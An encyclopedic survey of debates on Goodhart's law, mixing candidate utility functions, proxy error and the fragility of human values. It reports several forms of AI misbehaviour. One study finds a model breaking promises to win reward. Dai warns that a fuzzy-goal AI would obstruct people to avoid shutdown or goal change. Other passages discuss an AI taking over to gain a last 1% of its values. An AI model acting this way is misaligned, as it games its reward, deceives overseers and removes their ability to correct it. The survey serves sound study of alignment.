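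Even if the true utility function is among the candidates, the AI may sacrifice it. The function's weight determines the rate at which the AI will trade it against other candidates, but doesn't reserve any share of the resources for it. If that weight is below one half, the AI could choose an outcome that scores as low as possible on the true function because it suits all the others. Demski imagined an AI that gives a 50% probability each to the goals of making paperclips and making staples. If an object that works as both is larger than either, the AI will fill the universe with only paperclips or only staples. Demski allowed that real candidates would overlap more than this, since they would all have to fit the same evidence about people.

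Armstrong answered both points in the comments. He accepted that his approach needs realizability, meaning that the right utility function must be among the candidates, but said this holds by definition because he defines that function as the output of a construction procedure. The set of candidates would have to be large enough to leave nothing out. He also said that the one-half threshold applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply when a key variable is lost, the AI will probably limit the loss.

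The calculation above supports this second reply. With linear returns, the threshold is exactly one half, as Demski said, and with sharply diminishing returns, a weight of 5% is more than enough. The reply works only if the AI's candidates have curves of the right shape, which is Armstrong's fourth condition.

Demski conceded that defining utility by a construction procedure justifies a kind of realizability assumption, and said he might change his mind on further thought. But he still expected people to produce a more robust design without that assumption. He agreed that further assumptions were needed, but preferred to base them on the overlap between candidates rather than on resources. Armstrong concluded that extra information can reduce the Goodhart problem but that it wasn't clear whether it can remove it, which is a weaker claim than the one he made in April.

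Demski also mentioned that, instead of averaging the candidates, the AI could raise each one to the power of its weight and multiply the results. It would then never reduce one candidate to zero for the sake of the others. In the linear case above, preferences would get 5% of the resources instead of none. This rule has the same effect as assuming logarithmic returns, so it builds in the caution that Armstrong wanted designers to justify from what they know about human values.

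In its 2023 *AISC team report*, a group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, concluded that an agent with ideal beliefs about the true utility would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. But a real agent has only an estimate of those beliefs, so when it maximises according to that estimate, it is again maximising a proxy.

### Errors that remain dangerous

By July 2021 Armstrong had narrowed his claim. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* begins with the case where a goal omits a key variable, which he no longer hopes to solve by averaging. For example, no way of combining world GDP and human survival will make happiness part of an AI's goal.

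He then supposes that the AI has all the variables but isn't sure how each one matters. He sorts them into three types. Some are simply valuable, and the AI can trade them against one another. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and without them the valuable things count for nothing. The third type, which includes suffering, becomes disastrous in excess, so the penalty grows exponentially.

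Putting a variable in the wrong group can be as bad as forgetting it. An AI that treats conscious minds as merely valuable may trade them for more of something else, reducing the value of everything to zero. Errors in the numbers, such as how many candidates of each type really matter, usually do much less harm. For example, doubling the weight on an exponential penalty has the same effect as moving the danger point by about 0.7 units, which hardly matters if the AI stays well away from it.

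In the same post, Armstrong argues against the hard minimum that had worked well in the 2018 model. If one necessary variable is already below its critical level, an agent that looks only at the worst case will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. More generally, he thinks any good reason for caution is information about values, and designers should include it in the average so the AI can weigh it against other things. A commenter replied that this fails against an opponent. Someone crossing a minefield laid by a clever enemy may have to plan for the worst arrangement of mines, because the enemy will have chosen it.

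Armstrong's distinction doesn't solve the problem of variables that nobody has listed. He turned to what he calls model splintering, which concerns the move from one imperfect model of the world to another. He wanted an AI that could add variables to its goal as its knowledge and power grew.

A proxy that omits something people care about doesn't always do harm. The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a clearer condition for harm than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. In Neth's example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, and maximising a proxy that counts only happiness ends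 with a total of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Neth's result doesn't cover proxies with the wrong weights, which he treats as a separate kind.

### Random error

A learned goal will also contain errors that follow no neat pattern. Several recent papers treat the proxy as the true goal plus a random error, and examine what happens as an optimiser selects for ever higher proxy scores. The outcome depends largely on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error's distribution.

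Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the true goal and very large errors are rare enough (a light tail), selecting for high scores can raise true utility without limit. If very large errors are much more common (a heavy tail), an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error, and true utility falls back to the average it would have without any optimisation. They call this catastrophic, but it is much milder than the disasters Armstrong had in mind. They also tested two open reward models, programs that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. The scores were consistent with light tails, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors of such models are probably not independent of true quality.

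Optimising a proxy can also be harmful if its error has a thick enough tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, in this case, a higher score among the top-scoring options goes with a lower true value. They estimate that even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, being more selective than taking roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

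Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the proxy gradually stops distinguishing between the best options, but the true goal keeps rising. They call this the benign case. In another example, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to occur where the true goal is low, so optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter, so the tail alone is not enough to judge whether optimisation is safe when error and goal are linked.

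Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. This supports Armstrong's third condition, since a scale from 0 to 1 stops any candidate from winning because of one enormous score. But bounding the reward does not protect against errors in the shape of the goal. In the linear case above, both values lie between 0 and 1, and a maximiser still does nothing to satisfy people's preferences.

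All these arguments assume that the AI adopts the goal it is given, which current training doesn't ensure. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a late training version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. The model broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after they taught it that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after they taught it that the grader rewarded honesty.

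## Whether the acceptable range is wide, and whether acceptable is good enough

Under Armstrong's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, asked why, if a q close to 0 would be a disaster, 5% isn't too close. He also asked how much less satisfied people's preferences would be if q fell from 100% to 5%. If Up fell by half, and Up were the correct utility function, choosing 5% would be as bad as running a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, because getting half the value for certain has the same expected utility as a 50% chance of getting all of it and a 50% chance of getting none. Dai asked whether Armstrong would call such a loss "adequate".

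We can quantify this objection using the earlier calculation with a 5% weight, if we assume that Up alone is correct and that extinction has zero value.

| Returns, f(x) | Preferences, as a share of their maximum | Equivalent risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 0% | 100% |
| Square root: √x | 5% | 95% |
| Logarithmic: log(1 + 400x), scaled to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithmic: log(1 + 1,000,000x), scaled to 1 | 78% | 22% |
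| Levelling off: 1.001x/(x + 0.001) | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The last two curves both reach half their maximum with a thousandth of the resources. After that, the logarithmic curve gains only another sixth of the maximum with every tenfold increase, while the other reaches 91% after the first increase and 99% after the second. The logarithmic curve was steep enough to keep people well away from the edge, but under it they still lose as much, on Dai's measure, as they would from a 22% risk of extinction. For his objection not to apply at all, human values would have to level off almost completely.

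Armstrong replied that he found it hard to make sense of a "correct" utility function here. In his view, people have a bit of Up and a bit of Uh, no value of q is correct, and people can judge q only by other parts of their own underdefined preferences. The loss is smaller under this view. Judged by an even mix of the two values, a machine with a q of 5% and the steeper logarithmic curve achieves 94% of the best possible result.

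Armstrong agreed with Dai that his own argument was hand-wavy and tried to make it more formal. He argued that people hold many partly contradictory preferences, and that they mind losing one much more than they enjoy gaining one. Maximising any single preference tends to push the others to extremes, so a weighted mix or a smooth minimum represents a person better. A theory on which one of the extremes was correct would have to reject what people today want, and he saw no reason to follow it. As for being merely close to an extreme, he thought the important thing was for each preference to get "some positive traction". He conceded that a weight of 1% to 5% might not mean much, and that his answer was still too hand-wavy.

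That concession matters because giving a value positive weight doesn't guarantee that it will influence the outcome, as the linear case shows. A smooth minimum comes closer to what Armstrong wanted.

Dai had already asked what would be lost by settling for less in April 2019, in a comment on the post about defeating Goodhart. In that post, Armstrong described some of the vagueness in human values as "fuzziness", which would remain even if someone knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. Dai pointed out that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal would use resources on values that people might have but don't, and that over the whole future the waste could be astronomical. The AI would also have a reason to obstruct people who were still working out their values, because their conclusions might lead them to shut it down or change its goal. Preventing this would take a separate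 solution to corrigibility, the problem of making an AI accept correction, and the AI's safety would then depend mostly on that solution.

Armstrong answered that once research had gone as far as it could, people might choose to "accept the known loss to avoid the likely failure" of maximising a single best guess. He thought this choice was especially reasonable if human values have diminishing returns, but defensible even if they don't. If failure means losing everything, a guaranteed loss of 22% is worth accepting whenever the alternative has more than a 22% chance of failing. This is a good answer for someone who must choose between a fuzzy goal and a precise one that may be wrong. It doesn't consider the option of waiting until people understand their values better, and Armstrong didn't reply to the point about obstruction.

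### Good futures that fall far short of the best

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025), uses the same measure as Dai. It scores a future at 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as an even gamble between extinction and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any future above 0.5 is "mostly great".

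MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. They argue that on most plausible moral views it falls far below 0.5, though many readers would put it well above that.

Their first reason is that a single unnoticed moral error could eliminate most of the value, and one of their examples is close to Armstrong's choice between preferences and pleasure. Theories of wellbeing disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as knowledge and friendship, but today they give similar advice because money, health and education promote all three. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds could produce one without the others. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy, and that future would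 be nearly worthless if autonomy and growth matter.

They illustrate how much such errors matter by treating the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth 0.03. A quarter of futures are worth more than 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. For Armstrong, this would mean that if ten values each reached 78% of their maximum, the future would be worth 8% of its maximum, rather than the 78% given by a weighted average.

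Forethought's second argument concerns diminishing returns, on which Armstrong relies heavily. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe changes little, because humanity's contribution is probably so small compared with everything else that its value would still grow roughly in proportion to resources.

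That leaves theories with a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, where the result depends on how the theory counts bad things. If it adds up good and bad things separately, with a ceiling on each total, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars can miss the 0.5 mark because of one star system's worth of bad things. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, many futures count as mostly great. But such a theory also implies that if the good and bad in a universe exactly balanced, adding one happy star system could take it from worthless to mostly great.

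These are theories of what is good from an impartial standpoint. Armstrong's claim is about what people want, and few people want 20 billion galaxies. Someone who takes human preferences as the standard can therefore accept MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning and still expect returns to diminish sharply, while someone who wants an AI to do whatever is morally best has much less reason to expect this. MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay also sets aside moral views on which some pairs of futures cannot be compared, which they acknowledge is a substantial restriction.

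Armstrong said that few people would risk the survival of the universe to change q. Forethought considers this kind of choice for someone undecided between three moral theories that differ on whether value has limits.

| Outcome | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

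The answer depends on how the person puts the theories on a common scale. If the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same for all three, the cautious option is much better. If each theory has the same variance, the cautious option is only slightly better. If the person instead compares the theories in pairs and matches them where they seem to agree, the ambitious option is far better. Armstrong's remark plausibly describes how people feel, but the theories they are torn between don't settle whether the gamble is right.

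*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, argues that modeling a future's value as a product of factors between 0 and 1 is a major mistake because it leaves out futures worse than extinction, which people could easily bring about. If such futures are a serious possibility, avoiding them matters a great deal, and a merely adequate outcome becomes more attractive. The reply also argues that MacAskill understates his own conclusion, because with hundreds of factors an average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one.

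In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future with a tiny score need not be barren, since today's world with all the harm and pain removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A narrow target can also be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

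Armstrong and MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay can both be right, because Armstrong asks whether a future avoids disaster, while MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how far it falls short of the best. Their essay would weaken his argument only if he had claimed that all the futures he describes were nearly equally good.

### Whether small errors are fatal

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, questioned in 2019 whether a slightly wrong description of human values would lose everything. In the usual examples, she noted, someone writes down a definition and leaves out something like boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that has learned from many faces also makes mistakes, but its faces usually look like faces. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* makes a similar observation about Yudkowsky's essay: each example omits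 a whole dimension of value, but the conclusion covers much more than such omissions.

Grace also thought the argument relied on an AI taking over suddenly and keeping its values forever. If AI instead gradually became a large part of the world's systems, the outcome would depend on whether people could correct its errors faster than its influence grew. She pointed out that laws and social pressure already restrain many agents whose aims differ from broad human values, such as corporations. Even if correction came too slowly, she wasn't sure the result would be worse than a utopia that fell short of the best one.

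One commenter proposed testing Grace's analogy by finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like. He then quoted research on images optimised in this way, which were full of noise and patterns that mean nothing to people. This is a difficulty for Grace because a maximiser looks for the highest-scoring face, which is a different task from producing a typical one.

John Wentworth objected to the phrase "slightly wrong". He argued that two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in the AI's way of representing the world, and that nobody knows how to define the human sense of closeness precisely. Rohin Shah replied that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar, and predicted that systems with richer training data would form roughly human concepts. Wentworth agreed about concepts such as trees but not about values, and he thought a match between AI and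 human concepts was useless for safety if nobody could verify it. Much of their disagreement arose because Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted to know what anyone could guarantee.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in a later review of the debate that fragility measures sensitivity to errors, so it depends on which errors someone has in mind and on what happens after those errors. A machine that maximises a flawed goal may do far more damage than one that pursues the same goal mildly, and people are in less danger if they can still correct the machine.

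Turner mentioned a mathematical result showing that some errors are harmless even under full maximisation. If a proxy never differs from the true utility by more than ε, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true utility per time step. This is because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε, so the best option's true utility is at most 2ε higher.

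The result also applies to Armstrong's mix. If Up and Uh both run from 0 to 1, changing q by one percentage point changes the score of any outcome by at most 0.01. Using a q that is one point off therefore loses at most 0.02 of true utility, whatever the returns. With linear returns, such an error can still move the machine from one extreme to the other, but only when the two extremes score almost equally under the true mix. The guarantee holds only if the true utility is itself a weighted sum. If it is a product, the same switch can destroy all the utility. The guarantee also doesn't cover Armstrong's whole range, because the bound for a change from 5% to 95% is 1.8 on a scale that only goes up to 1.

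A small error in how a goal is written can also make the goal completely wrong. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, which changes about one bit and produces the worst possible outcome. But where values vary smoothly with a few numerical parameters, a small change in those parameters usually changes the best outcome only slightly. According to the statement, a substantial share of the approximations that an AI might really acquire would probably be catastrophic and a substantial share would probably be good, but it doesn't estimate either share.

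Wentworth replied to Turner that fragility is still a useful idea if people specify the kind of distance they mean. After a sudden takeover, the relevant distance depends on which outcomes the AI regards as similar. In an economy run by competing AI systems, it might depend on which outcomes are similarly profitable. He and Turner agreed that a more exact question is when the best reachable worlds under the altered utility function are also nearly the best under the original. Wentworth compared this to standing on a hilltop that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, where errors along the flat directions lose little value. He warned that this toy model had a long list of problems.

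Cross and colleagues give a partial answer in a simpler model than the restaurant model. They find that if the researchers' description of human values contains any non-trivial error, it fails to rule out at least one catastrophic value function. They also find that people can tolerate a larger error if they regard more of the possible states of the world as perfect. By this reasoning, easily satisfied values are also less fragile, so the two disputes are connected.

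In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined fragility as the claim that if two agents' considered values differ slightly, a future optimised intensely for one will be poor by the standards of the other. He treated whether people's values would still differ after careful reflection as a separate question, and guessed that small variations on one person would often end up agreeing. When he tried to imagine the ideal futures of various other people, he thought he might well find those futures pretty great.

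An AI takeover doesn't depend on fragility either. If taking control were easy, an AI that could get 99% of what it wanted from a human-run world might still take over to get the last 1%. Fragility would then affect how people fared afterwards. If taking control were hard and risky, fragility could affect the decision itself, because an AI that expected to find the human future worthless would have more reason to take the risk.

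Carlsmith's examples of fairly similar values include pleasure and preference satisfaction, the two values Armstrong combines. Carlsmith expects mild pursuit of either to lead to similar behaviour, but extreme optimisation to lead to different behaviour. Armstrong includes both in the goal, so he doesn't have to choose between them.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Hanson (2025) objects that arguments like Yudkowsky and Soares's would apply equally to human descendants whose values change. If people can't predict what a mind will want after training or selection has changed it, and if minds worth caring about are rare, then those descendants probably won't be worth caring about either. Some people answered that AI might change faster, but Hanson expects human culture to change values quickly too. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about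 later wants, and that all influence must come early. His comparison is a problem for anyone who fears every change in values, but it doesn't show that changes in AI would be as mild as changes between human generations.

### What counts as an error if no goal is the true one

Dai's figures and Turner's bound both assume that a true utility function exists. In a comment under Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner went further than Armstrong and wrote that Up, as well as q, could take many forms, because many different functions extend a person's behaviour equally well to situations they have never faced.

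Steiner developed this idea in a sequence of posts that began in August 2021. He calls the usual picture, in which a proxy diverges from a person's True Values, Absolute Goodhart. He thinks it misleads people about value learning because a human is a physical system, and there are several reasonable ways to describe what it wants. In his alternative, Relative Goodhart, optimisation makes one reasonable model of a person's values diverge from the others. In the final post, *Goodhart: Endgame* (2021), he says the aim is to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", which is a much larger target than a single point.

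An AI can still go wrong on this account. It can model people in a way they would reject, or settle conflicts between their preferences in a way they dislike. Steiner illustrates the second with a person who likes both dancing and sugar. An AI that kept him at home eating sugar forever would be obviously wrong, even though no formula gives the right balance. An AI can also push the world into a state where the notion of human preference breaks down, so that it no longer makes sense to say that people want one thing or another. Steiner therefore denies that such a state might be a hidden paradise.

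Steiner's view leads to a different rule for combining models. Suppose nine models of someone's taste in food rate a meal at 2 out of 10 and a tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so an AI that maximises the average will serve the meal. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models, or penalise disagreement between models. He thinks simple averaging makes sense if one model is true and nobody knows which, but not if all of them are acceptable descriptions of the same person. Armstrong's requirement that the models share a common scale would remove much of the problem in this example, since capping the tenth rating at 10 lowers the average to 2.8. Steiner and Armstrong would still disagree, because Armstrong wanted designers to put any reason for caution into the average itself.

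Steiner calls his position very similar to Armstrong's, but he puts less effort into building imperfect models of people with existing tools and more into finding ways for an AI to learn how people want it to model them. He doesn't present the sequence as a solution. One of the unsolved problems he lists is how an AI should compare preferences across different models of the world.

His approach to the mix of preference and pleasure would be to judge an outcome by each reasonable account of what the person wants. With the steeper logarithmic curve, a q of 5% gives 78% of the maximum on one account and 99.6% on the other. An even split gives 95% on both, so the middle of the range is easy to defend without knowing a true q. With linear returns, an even split gives only 50% on each, and no other split does better on both.

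A commenter on the sequence doubted that the problem gets easier if we stop assuming people have true values. He argued that Goodhart's law shows how hard it is to aim at the right values even in the best case, where they exist, and that the difficulty remains or gets worse if they don't. Steiner replied that he wanted a way to talk about an AI going wrong without assuming a unique standard. People would still have to decide which models of themselves are reasonable, and a model that left out something they cared about could make a terrible future look acceptable.
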